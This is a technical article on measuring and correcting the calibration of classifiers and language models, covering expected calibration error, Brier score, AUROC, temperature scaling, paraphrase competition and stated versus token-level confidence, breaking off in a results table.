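# Calibration of a language model's expressed confidence, compared with expected calibration error and temperature scaling for softmax probabilities

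## How calibration is measured for a classifier

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It expresses confidence through the probability it computes for each possible next token and through what it writes, such as "I'm 80% sure" or "probably". Confidence is calibrated when it matches the rate of success, so that 80% of the answers with confidence 0.8 are right. Researchers developed the usual tools for checking and repairing calibration, expected calibration error and temperature scaling, on classifiers, which are programs that pick one label from a fixed list. They now apply these tools to language models too, but disagree about whether a model's words should match how often the model is right, the probabilities inside it, what readers conclude, or the evidence. Classifiers are simpler because the list of possible answers is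 closed and each answer has a probability.

### From logits to confidence

Take a classifier that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and foxes. For each photograph it computes one number per label, the logit. Logits can be negative and have no fixed scale. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

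Here $z_k$ is the logit of label $k$. For logits of 3 (cat), 1 (dog) and 0 (fox), the exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, and the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The classifier picks "cat", and its confidence is the probability of that label, 0.84.

Measuring a classifier's calibration requires comparing its answers with the true labels. The softmax guarantees only that the probabilities are positive and add up to one, so answers given with 84% confidence may be right more or less than 84% of the time.

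### Perfect calibration and its estimate

Later studies of classifiers mostly start from the definition in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* by Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017). A classifier is perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid \hat{P}=p)=p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the label it picks, $Y$ the true label and $\hat{P}$ its confidence. The definition concerns groups of predictions. A given photograph either shows a cat or does not, so a single confidence of 0.84 cannot be well or badly calibrated on its own. The definition also covers only the label the classifier picked. A stricter version, which Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) set out in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* before adopting the weaker one for practical reasons, requires every probability in the output to match, including the 0.11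 for "dog".

Confidence varies continuously, so a finite test set rarely contains two predictions with exactly the same confidence, let alone enough to compute a success rate. Analysts therefore cannot check the definition of calibration directly, so they group predictions into bins, such as all those with confidence between 0.8 and 0.9, and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy, the share of its predictions that are correct. A reliability diagram plots accuracy on the vertical axis against confidence on the horizontal axis. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, because accuracy is lower than confidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

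The diagram leaves out how many predictions each bin holds, and a large gap in a nearly empty bin matters little. Expected calibration error (ECE), which Guo and colleagues took from earlier work by Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, weights each gap by the size of its bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $M$ is the number of bins, $n$ is the number of predictions, $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. An ECE of zero means that average confidence equals accuracy in every bin. ECE has several statistical weaknesses, including that its value depends partly on how the analyst chooses the bins.

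### Ten answers, three scores

Suppose a classifier gives ten answers. Five have confidence 0.9, and four of those are right. The other five have confidence 0.6, and two of those are right.

In this example of expected calibration error (ECE), a classifier's answers are split evenly between two confidence bins. In the first bin, average confidence is 0.9 and accuracy is 0.8, a gap of 0.1. In the second, average confidence is 0.6 and accuracy is 0.4, a gap of 0.2. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15, so the average gap between confidence and accuracy is 15 percentage points. The classifier is overconfident in both bins, but this can't be determined from the ECE alone because the formula uses absolute values.

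The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 0.9 costs 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81. At 0.6 the costs are 0.16 and 0.36. The ten costs add up to 2.25, so the score is 0.225, and lower is better. No bins enter into it. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, count this in its favour, along with the fact that it is a proper score: a forecaster minimises the expected penalty by reporting the true probability. (They apply it to the probabilities of all the labels; the version here scores only the answer given.)

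AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The example has six right answers and four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the wrong answer does in 2, and the other 10 are ties. The AUROC is therefore (12 + 5) / 24, or 0.71. Assigning confidence at random would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

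The three scores can change independently. If the classifier had given all ten answers a confidence of 0.6, its overall accuracy, the ECE would be zero. The AUROC would drop to 0.5, because identical confidences cannot separate right answers from wrong ones, and the Brier score would worsen slightly to 0.24. Correcting the 0.9s to 0.8 and the 0.6s to 0.4 would also bring the ECE to zero, but it would leave the AUROC at 0.71 and improve the Brier score to 0.20. The Brier score therefore depends on both calibration and discrimination, while ECE depends only on calibration and AUROC only on the order of the confidences.

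### Temperature scaling

Correcting each group of answers by hand works when there are two groups. Temperature scaling does something similar for a whole classifier with a single number. The engineer trains the network, freezes it, and from then on divides every logit by a constant $T$, the temperature, before applying the softmax. For the photograph above, the result is:

| Label | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
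|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Dog | 1 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Fox | 0 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities and lowers confidence, and all labels approach the same probability as $T$ grows. A temperature below 1 sharpens the probabilities, and the top label's probability approaches 1 as $T$ approaches zero. Dividing the logits by a positive number does not change which one is largest, so the answer remains "cat" at every temperature and accuracy does not change.

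To choose $T$, the engineer runs the frozen network on labelled examples that it did not see in training and searches for the value with the lowest negative log-likelihood, which is the sum, over the examples, of −ln of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. If the photograph shows a cat, going from $T=1$ to $T=2$ raises its term in the sum from 0.17 to 0.46. If it shows a fox, the term falls from 3.17 to 1.96. A higher temperature therefore lowers the total when confident mistakes are common enough. At the best $T$, the increases and decreases from a small further change cancel out across all the examples. Guo and colleagues found this value in about ten steps of a standard solver, which took a fraction of a second.

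For a classifier with two labels, changing the temperature also preserves the order of confidences across examples, so the AUROC does not change. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models that moderate online content, points out that a better temperature therefore cannot improve the choice of which items to send to a human reviewer, because the least confident items stay the same. With three or more labels, the order can change a little. At $T=1$, logits of 2, 0 and −10 give a confidence of 0.88, and logits of 2.8, 0 and 0 give 0.89. At $T=2$, the confidences are 0.73 and 0.67, so the order is reversed.

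### What the experiments of 2017 found

Guo and colleagues began with a puzzle about progress. LeNet, a five-layer image network of 1998 design, had an average confidence close to its accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. A 110-layer network of a newer type, ResNet, made far fewer errors on the same photographs, but its confidence ran well ahead of its accuracy. They then trained classifiers on six image datasets and four text datasets, measured the ECE with 15 bins, fitted several corrections on held-out data and measured again. Before correction most of the ECEs lay between 4% and 10%. A selection of their results, with ECE and error rate in per cent:

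| Dataset and network | Test error | ECE before | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 27.83 | 16.53 | 1.26 |
| CIFAR-100, LeNet-5 | 44.92 | 4.85 | 2.02 |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes), ResNet-152 | 22.31 | 5.48 | 1.86 |
| 20 News (articles by topic), averaging network | 20.06 | 8.02 | 4.11 |
| Reuters (articles by topic), averaging network | 2.97 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

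The drop in ECE from 16.53% to 1.26% made temperature scaling well known. More flexible corrections often did worse. Matrix scaling, which replaces the single number with a full table of weights, raised the ECE of the same ResNet to 25.49%, because thousands of parameters overfit a validation set of 5,000 images. On photographs of car models, a simple binning method reached 1.74%, against 2.35% for temperature scaling, so the paper slightly overstates its results when it claims that temperature scaling beat every other method on the image tasks. The exceptions are small and don't change the main finding. Most of the miscalibration in these networks was general overconfidence, which one number can remove.

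Reuters is the one dataset where temperature scaling did not reduce ECE. The classifier made few errors and was already well calibrated, so there was little to gain. ECE rose by 0.06 points, equivalent to about one article in a test set of 2,189, and Guo and colleagues suspected that the increase came from the choice of bins or data split. The negative log-likelihood, which temperature scaling minimises, fell slightly, from 0.102 to 0.099, but a lower value does not necessarily mean a lower ECE.

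"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" suggests that miscalibration comes from network size, weaker regularisation (the techniques that restrain a network from fitting its training data too closely) and the training loss, though it does not claim to have proved causation. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still reduce the loss by pushing the probabilities towards 1. In one run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the negative log-likelihood on the same test data got worse.

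### Newer networks

Minderer and colleagues tested 180 image models from 16 families and found exceptions to the rule that more accurate networks are worse calibrated, which readers had taken from this work. Two recent designs that do without the convolutions of older image networks, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, were among the most accurate and the best calibrated. They kept their lead in calibration after temperature scaling, so a better average level of confidence does not fully explain it. Within most families, larger models had a lower error rate but a somewhat higher ECE, so a weaker form of the rule still holds. The amount of training data made little difference. For one ResNet variant, the ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 as the pretraining set grew from 1.3 million to 300 million images.

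Two later studies differ on whether more accurate networks are better calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared six networks on ImageNet and found that the newest three had the lowest error rates and the highest ECEs. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for a Vision Transformer. The newest networks tended to be underconfident, however, whereas Guo's ResNets were overconfident. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) examined 326 models and found that more accurate ones tended to have lower calibration error, which agrees with the findings of Minderer's team and contradicts those of Guo's. Models that match images to written labels without task-specific training were an exception, with much higher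 calibration error than ordinary classifiers built on the same kind of network.

A correlation over 326 models is better evidence of a trend than a comparison of six, and it allows for exceptions such as ConvNeXt. The two studies also compute calibration error differently, so their figures can't be compared directly. Neither study supports the idea that modern classifiers are overconfident by default. Temperatures below 1 are now common. In *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026), two classifiers of brain tumour scans needed an average temperature of 0.62, which raised their confidence and cut the ECE from about 0.07 to 0.02 without changing accuracy.

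### When the held-out data do not match

A temperature fitted on one dataset may not suit another. Guo and colleagues assumed that training, held-out and test data all come from the same distribution, which is often untrue in use. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted temperatures on chest X-rays from CheXpert and applied them unchanged to X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. All the temperatures lay between 0.74 and 0.82, because the models were underconfident on CheXpert. On MIMIC-CXR, the ECE improved in only some cases, while confidence in wrong answers rose in all of them. An average over all answers can hide this rise, because the benefit of raising confidence in the many right answers offsets the harm of raising it in the few wrong ones.

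Hekler and colleagues saw the same failure when they corrupted ImageNet photographs with noise, blur and other distortions. At the two highest levels of corruption, temperature scaling increased the ECE of one network, EVA, by 0.018 and 0.034. In tests of 420 models on eight tasks, Roschewitz and colleagues found that the most effective partial remedy for single models was to add a small number of unrelated images, in their case pictures of textures, to the data used to fit the correction. Improving calibration on unfamiliar data often worsened it on familiar data.

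The method also assumes that every held-out example has one correct label, as *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) points out. If six of ten radiologists see pneumonia in an image and the dataset records only the majority label, confidence near 1 on such images counts as good calibration even though the experts disagree.

### The signals a language model offers

When a language model serves as a classifier, the same calibration tools apply with little change. *Safety-Flag* applied them to content moderation. Every general-purpose model in the benchmark was overconfident, with fitted temperatures from 2.7 to 9.0, and using one temperature per model cut the ECE of the decision probabilities by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. When a model answers a question in its own words, there is no one obvious number for its confidence, so researchers use four signals.

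Token probability is the closest equivalent to classifier confidence. The model's softmax gives each token of the answer a probability, and the product of these is the probability of the whole answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36. Longer answers get smaller products, so *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean, which is 0.71 in this example. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) notes that many commercial providers do not disclose their models' logits. Outsiders must then estimate confidence from the text alone.

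Stated confidence is a number the model writes in its response. The user asks for an answer and the probability that it is correct, and the model writes, say, "0.8". Since the number is already on a scale from 0 to 1, an analyst can use it directly to compute ECE. Hedges, such as "probably" or "I am not very sure", convey uncertainty without a number, so the analyst has to assign one, for example by asking people what probability a phrase suggests to them or by having a second model interpret it in context.

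Sampling agreement estimates confidence without asking the model to state it. The analyst asks the model the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how many answers agree. If seven out of ten match, the confidence estimate is 0.7. Free-text answers can differ in wording but mean the same thing, so analysts often use a separate language model to decide whether one answer implies another. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) groups 27 confidence estimation methods by whether they rely on token probabilities, consistency between samples, or the model's own report.

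A model's stated confidence and its token probability can differ for the same answer. Kim and Kang compared the two across five openly available models and four sets of questions. They held the answers fixed and computed both the stated confidence and the token probability under the prompt that had produced those answers. The ECE averaged 0.433 for the stated confidence and 0.308 for the token probability.

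## Why a calibrated softmax does not make calibrated sentences

An image classifier's softmax has a single entry for "cat", which holds all the probability the classifier assigns to cats. A language model's softmax covers tokens, so no single entry holds the probability that the capital of Australia is Canberra. Multiplying token probabilities gives the probability of a string of text, but many strings can express the same answer, and a string can also include words about how sure the answer is. A model with calibrated token probabilities can therefore still write "definitely" too often.

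### One answer, many strings

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia and it has only five possible replies, with these invented probabilities:

| Reply | Probability of the string | City named |
|---|---|---|
| "Sydney" | 0.30 | Sydney |
| "Canberra" | 0.28 | Canberra |
| "It's Canberra" | 0.22 | Canberra |
| "The capital of Australia is Canberra" | 0.15 | Canberra |
| "I think it's Sydney" | 0.05 | Sydney |

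The model names Canberra 65% of the time, but it words that answer in several ways, so the most probable single string is "Sydney". The string "Canberra" has a probability of only 0.28. If the model is right on 65% of such questions, an analyst who uses that string's probability as the model's confidence will wrongly conclude that the model is badly underconfident.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, described this problem in multiple-choice tests. One question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model gives much of its probability to "Bathtub", which is correct but not on the list, leaving less for "Whirlpool bath". When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When the option read "U.S. of A."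 instead, it gave "Canada" the higher probability.

A later paper, *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), measures the competition by adding up the probability of the unlisted synonyms. With "Canberra" and "Sydney" as the listed options, the synonyms in the table hold 0.37 and 0.05, for a total of 0.42. Competition cannot change which option comes first if the unlisted strings hold less probability than the gap between the top two options. Here the gap is only 0.02, so competition can change the order. If the two one-word replies had 0.60 and 0.20, the remaining 0.20 would be too little to put Sydney first, but 0.60 might still understate how often the model names Canberra.

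Holtzman's team proposed dividing each option's probability given the question by its probability after a short neutral prompt, so that answers are not penalized for rare phrasing. With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%. It lowered accuracy on the easier half of ARC, another science test, from 73.5% to 63.3%. The resulting ratio can help to choose an option, but it is not a confidence because it can exceed 1.

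An answer's probability also depends on its length. At 0.95 per token, a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.60 and a forty-token answer 0.13, whatever the answers claim. Taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities removes this penalty, but it can hide a low probability on the one token that determines whether the answer is correct. For example, "Canberra" might have a probability of 0.5 as a one-word reply. If it also has 0.5 in "The capital of Australia is Canberra", and each of the five words before it has 0.99, the geometric mean is 0.88 (counting each word as one token), even though the probability of "Canberra" has not changed.

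### Likely to be written and likely to be true

Adding up the probabilities of the paraphrases gives the probability that the model will name Canberra. This need not equal the probability that Canberra is the right answer, even if the model predicts text perfectly.

Suppose a bag holds 60 red balls and 40 blue ones. A model that completes written records of draws should continue "The ball was" with "red" 60% of the time, so its token probability equals the frequency of red. A model that has to give its best guess about the next ball should answer "red" every time, with a token probability of 1, even though the guess is right only 60% of the time. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) distinguishes estimating a distribution from predicting an outcome in this way, and concludes that models trained to give their best guess should have token probabilities systematically above their chance of being correct.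 On this argument, a chat model's high token probability may result from its task rather than from a mistake about the world.

Even a model trained only to continue text learns what people write, which is not always true. If most writers repeat a misconception, the model can predict the next word accurately by giving the misconception a high probability.

### Why greedy text does not change

Temperature scaling does not change the answer a model writes under greedy decoding, so expressions of confidence such as "probably", "certainly" and "90%" stay the same. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, and temperature scaling does not change which token that is. The first token is therefore the same. The second depends only on the prompt and the first token, so it is also the same, and so on until the answer ends.

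Temperature scaling can reduce ECE to zero without changing how confident a model's sentences sound. Suppose a model answers 100 true-or-false questions. Each time, it assigns a probability of 0.9 to "True" or "False" and 0.1 to the other, writes the more probable one, and adds "without a doubt". It gets 70 right, so the ECE of its token probabilities is 0.20. A temperature of about 2.6 lowers each 0.9 to 0.7 and brings the ECE to zero, but all 100 answers still end in "without a doubt".

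*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that temperature scaling is the only linear correction that never changes the top label, where a linear correction multiplies the logits by a matrix of weights and adds a constant to each. Any other linear correction can therefore change the text produced by greedy decoding, but it loses the guarantee that accuracy will stay the same. Some nonlinear corrections are more flexible than temperature scaling and keep this guarantee by preserving the top label, so they also leave greedily decoded text unchanged.

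Another of their results, which they trace to work from the 1970s, concerns temperature scaling of a single softmax. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Among all distributions with a given entropy, the temperature-scaled one has the lowest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. Temperature scaling thus sets the overall level of uncertainty and changes as little else as possible, without adding any new evidence about the question.

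### What temperature does to sampled text

Most chat systems do not always write the top token. They draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, and here temperature does change the words. Suppose a model can begin its reply to the question about Australia with three tokens:

| First token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 3 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
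| "Probably" | 2 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| "Sydney" | 0 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

Whether a higher temperature makes an overconfident model hedge more often depends on which wording the model already favoured. Here, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 makes the hedge more common, from 12% of replies to 33%. If "Probably" had the logit of 3 and "Canberra" the logit of 2, the same change would make the hedge rarer, from 88% to 55%. A higher temperature also makes the wrong answer, "Sydney", more common, and nothing ensures that the hedges go with the wrong answers.

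Temperature does not reliably control how varied a text is. For a single softmax, Mattei and Loureiro confirm that a higher temperature always spreads the probability more evenly, by practically any measure. A language model applies the temperature separately at each token, because rescaling the probabilities of whole texts would require a sum over every possible text. Mattei and Loureiro use a toy model to show that this shortcut can reverse the effect. The model writes two tokens, each 0 or 1. The first is almost a coin flip, with 1 slightly more likely. After a 0 the second token is nearly certain, and after a 1 it is almost a coin flip again. Lowering the temperature makes the model start with 1 more often, which leads to more varied text. In their example, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 reduces the entropy of the two-token text from about 1.55 to 1.52 bits. The drop is tiny,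 and they leave open whether the effect matters in real language models.

### Two uses of one formula

"Temperature" refers to two settings that share a formula. An engineer fits the calibration temperature on labelled data, while a user or developer sets the decoding temperature by hand, usually to make text more or less varied. The two can have different values in the same system. For example, a program can generate answers greedily, then compute their probabilities at a temperature of 2.6 and display these beside the text.

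Some methods choose a calibration temperature without labels. *BaseCal* (2026) compares its own method with one of these, DACA, which chooses the temperature that brings a chat model's probabilities closest to those of the base model it was trained from. This works to the extent that the base model is well calibrated.

A decoding temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), which used a language model to estimate demand for branded goods, the model chose Pampers about as often over 1,000 runs at this temperature as its token probabilities implied. Above 1.8, its replies became erratic and nonsensical. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) argues that the spread of sampled answers cannot reliably reveal a model's confidence, because the user chooses the temperature, whereas any confidence the model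 has must lie in its weights. Using a temperature of 1 for every measurement makes the choice less arbitrary but does not prove that 1 is the right value.

Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, found that fitting a single temperature improved both the calibration and the discrimination of confidence in the meaning of sampled answers. The fitted temperature did better than the fixed temperatures researchers commonly use and than more flexible corrections of the token probabilities. Temperature scaling can therefore improve a confidence score that an analyst computes from the model's probabilities, but a reader who sees only one answer and its hedge does not see that score.

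### Calibrating the token "90"

Calibrating every token probability does not necessarily calibrate the confidence a model states in words. In the statement "I am 90% sure", the softmax gives some probability to "90" as the next token after "I am". If that probability is calibrated, then among all the places where the model gives "90" a probability of 0.3, the text continues with "90" in 30% of them. The correct label for this prediction is the number the writer put down, whether or not the writer's claim was true.

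The better a language model imitates overconfident writers, the more closely it copies their overconfidence. In a hypothetical quiz forum, half the answers come with "I am 90% sure" and half with "I am 50% sure", and nothing in the question predicts which. The people who write "90" are right 60% of the time. A model that has learned this forum perfectly gives the token "90" a probability of 0.5, which is perfectly calibrated because "90" appears half the time. But if the model's answers are as good as the forum's, those it states with 90% confidence are right only 60% of the time, a gap of 30 percentage points.

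Dividing the logits by a temperature would not fix this. It could make the model write "90" more or less often relative to other tokens, but answers marked "90" would still be right 60% of the time. Changing 90% to 60% after the model has written it is a different operation, since it acts on the stated number and needs data on which answers were right. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its experiments, treating the observed probability distribution over verbal responses to a given prompt as an indirect measurement of the probability supported by the evidence.

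### GPT-4's answer letters

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the calibration of two versions of GPT-4. The base model was trained only to predict the next token of documents. The other version also had post-training, which included reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that rewards the kinds of answers people prefer. OpenAI tested both on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, and used the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D as the confidence in each option. The ECE was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 for the post-trained model.

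Calibration error thus rose about tenfold. Forgetting is unlikely to explain the increase, because the two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice questions across the exams in the report. Each answer was a single letter from a closed list, so GPT-4 was in effect a four-way classifier, and paraphrase and length played no part. OpenAI did not compare these probabilities with anything the model wrote about its confidence. The result therefore supports a narrower claim than the one people still cite it for, that chat models have lost a sense of their own uncertainty.

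*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) has the same limit, noting that it could test calibration only on multiple-choice questions, where it could score every option. On questions from the United States medical licensing exam, answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with only 55% for answers with a similar probability from its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

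Later studies disagree about how consistently post-training harms calibration. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), a benchmark of long scientific answers, reviews earlier studies and describes base models as consistently better calibrated than their instruction-tuned versions, which are further trained to follow requests. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on sorting users' requests by purpose. The instruction-tuned version was worse calibrated in five pairs and better in three. For Qwen2.5-7B, tuning reduced the ECE from 0.173 to 0.066. The study used an approximate measure of confidence in free text and a narrow task, so its findings do not overturn the GPT-4 result, but they show that post-training does not always harm calibration.

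### Grouping answers by meaning

The problem of paraphrases has a solution, and it gives the best case for thinking that calibration extends beyond tokens. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, turn a language model back into a classifier whose labels are meanings. They sample 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1. For most questions, a second language model then reduces each answer to a short standard form, so that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all become "Paris". For short answers and worked solutions in mathematics, a simple program extracts the final result. The probability of an answer $k$ to a question $x$ is the sum over all the strings $z$ that the grouping function $B$ assigns to it:

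$$P(k \mid x)=\sum_{z:\,B(x,z)=k} p(z \mid x)$$

The share of the 50 samples in each group estimates this sum. The model's confidence is the share of the largest group, which is the sampling agreement for its most common answer. Calibration then has its usual meaning, with each question counted once. In the table about Australia, the model gives the correct answer, Canberra, with a grouped confidence of 0.65.

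They applied this test to models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions, in more than 650 evaluations. Nearly all base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were well calibrated. Small models were about as well calibrated as large ones, although they got fewer answers right. No one had trained these models to estimate their own accuracy.

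Nakkiran's team explains this using the loss that training minimises. Suppose that, on some group of questions, a base model gives 70% to its most common answer, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. If there are just two possible answers, lowering the 70% to 60% reduces the average loss from 0.696 to 0.673. Training should already have found an improvement this simple. The team proves that a model is perfectly calibrated over groups of answers exactly when no improvement of this kind remains. They assume that training finds the improvements that are easy to learn, and have only partial proofs of this.

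To make the improvement, the network has to adjust its first token according to how its probability will divide among the answers. If this explanation is right, calibration should be good only where the network can work out this division from the question alone. To test this, small add-ons were trained to forecast the distribution of a model's own answers before it wrote anything, using base models of five sizes and grade-school mathematics problems. The models whose answers the add-ons could forecast well were also better calibrated.

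This condition no longer holds with chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, because the model often cannot determine the answer to a hard problem until it has reasoned through it. On the mathematics problems, base models that reasoned first became underconfident. If 60% of the reasoning chains reach the right answer and the rest are spread over many wrong ones, the model's confidence in the most common answer is 0.6, but that answer is almost always correct.

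Post-training usually had the opposite effect and made models overconfident. The clearest comparison is between three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and a version trained further on example answers, with the same kind of loss, were better calibrated. A third version, also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, was significantly miscalibrated. This fits the explanation, since preference training no longer penalises the model for probabilities that differ from the frequencies of right answers. It also fits the example of the coloured balls, where a model meant to give its best guess should say "red" every time.

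### The words that grouping removes

The experiments show that probabilities over meanings can be calibrated in base models, so token probabilities reflect more than spelling and style. They do not test whether the model's sentences express that confidence. The grouping function puts "Definitely Paris" and "Paris, but I'm only guessing" in the same group, so a model that wrote "definitely" in all 50 answers would get the same calibration error as one that hedged in all 50, provided that they named the same cities. Nakkiran and colleagues leave confidence that a model puts into words outside the scope of their paper.

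The calibrated number exists only after an analyst has collected and grouped many samples, but a user typically reads one answer. That answer usually comes from a post-trained model, often after a chain of thought, the conditions under which calibration was least reliable. Putting that number into the text takes a further step. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes methods that train a model to state a confidence or add a hedge based on how often its sampled answers agree, while its distribution of answers stays largely the same. The paper's own method changes the distribution of answers without training any statement about confidence. Researchers can train either the distribution or the stated confidence without training the other, which is a good reason to measure them separately.

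Nakkiran's definition allows any grouping, so an analyst could group answers by stated confidence and ignore the city, with one group for "90% sure" and another for "50% sure". The model would then be calibrated if its probability of stating 90% matched how often the reference answers state it. On the quiz forum, a model could pass this test perfectly and still be wrong in four out of ten answers it called 90% sure.

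## The view that words should be scored by how often they are right

Counting right answers is the simplest way to expose the false "90% sure" on the quiz forum. An analyst can check the answers marked 90% and find the 30-point gap between confidence and accuracy without looking at token probabilities. On this view, a model that writes "90%" is making a forecast, like a meteorologist who gives a 90% chance of rain, and classical metrics already exist for scoring forecasts.

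ECE, the Brier score and AUROC need only a confidence between 0 and 1 and a right-or-wrong label for each answer. The confidence can be a softmax probability, a number the model states, or a hedge converted into a probability. The label comes from the test's existing grading method, such as an answer key or, for a computer program, a set of automatic checks.

People can also use the result to decide which answers to check. If answers marked 90% are right 90% of the time, a clinic can accept those and send the rest to a doctor. If two models each get nine questions in ten right, one that gives low confidence to most of its mistakes is more useful than one that sounds sure of everything. Most users see only the text, so the calibration of the confidence expressed there matters more to them than the calibration of hidden probabilities.

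### The argument that only adoption is missing

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, argue that calibration methods exist but that researchers outside a small specialty don't use them. They reviewed the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. Each report gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none gave a calibration score. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 was an exception, but later releases did not follow it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call their review an illustration, and it may have missed isolated cases. They want every benchmark result to include a calibration score next to the main score, and they want reviewers to treat its absence as a flaw in method.

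Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has no section on calibration, but it reports how the model handles factual questions that it must answer from memory. Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more right and more wrong answers. Because declining to answer signals low confidence, these counts give some evidence of when the model answers and when it abstains, but they don't measure whether the answers it marks "80%" are right 80% of the time.

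The adoption argument is convincing for tests with an answer key, where a calibration score would add one column to a table. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense concede that stated confidence depends on how the prompt is phrased, and that it reflects both whether the model has some internal sign of uncertainty and whether it puts that uncertainty into words accurately.

### From arithmetic problems to 80 models

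Researchers began scoring a model's words this way only a few years ago. In 2022, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in answers to arithmetic problems, and its stated confidence stayed moderately well calibrated on kinds of problems that differed from the training set. In 2023, Katherine Tian and colleagues asked chat models for a probability without this special training. On factual questions, the stated probabilities were often better calibrated than the token probabilities. In 2024, Miao Xiong and colleagues compared ways of prompting for confidence and found that models tended to be overconfident regardless of the prompt. In Kim and Kang's later comparison, token probabilities had the lower ECE, so Tian's result does not hold everywhere.

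Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison of the signals in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*. They tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. One prompt asked for a short analysis, an answer letter, a confidence from 0 to 100 and, where the model was unsure, a hedge, so each response yielded all three signals. The token signal was the geometric mean of the token probabilities over the response. To score the hedges, a second language model read the response with the stated number removed and estimated how sure it sounded.

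On average, hedges did about 10% better than the next-best signal on both ECE and AUROC. The averages hide a good deal of variation:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, token | ECE, stated | ECE, hedges | AUROC, token | AUROC, stated | AUROC, hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.791 | 0.074 | 0.176 | 0.166 | 0.684 | 0.748 | 0.748 |
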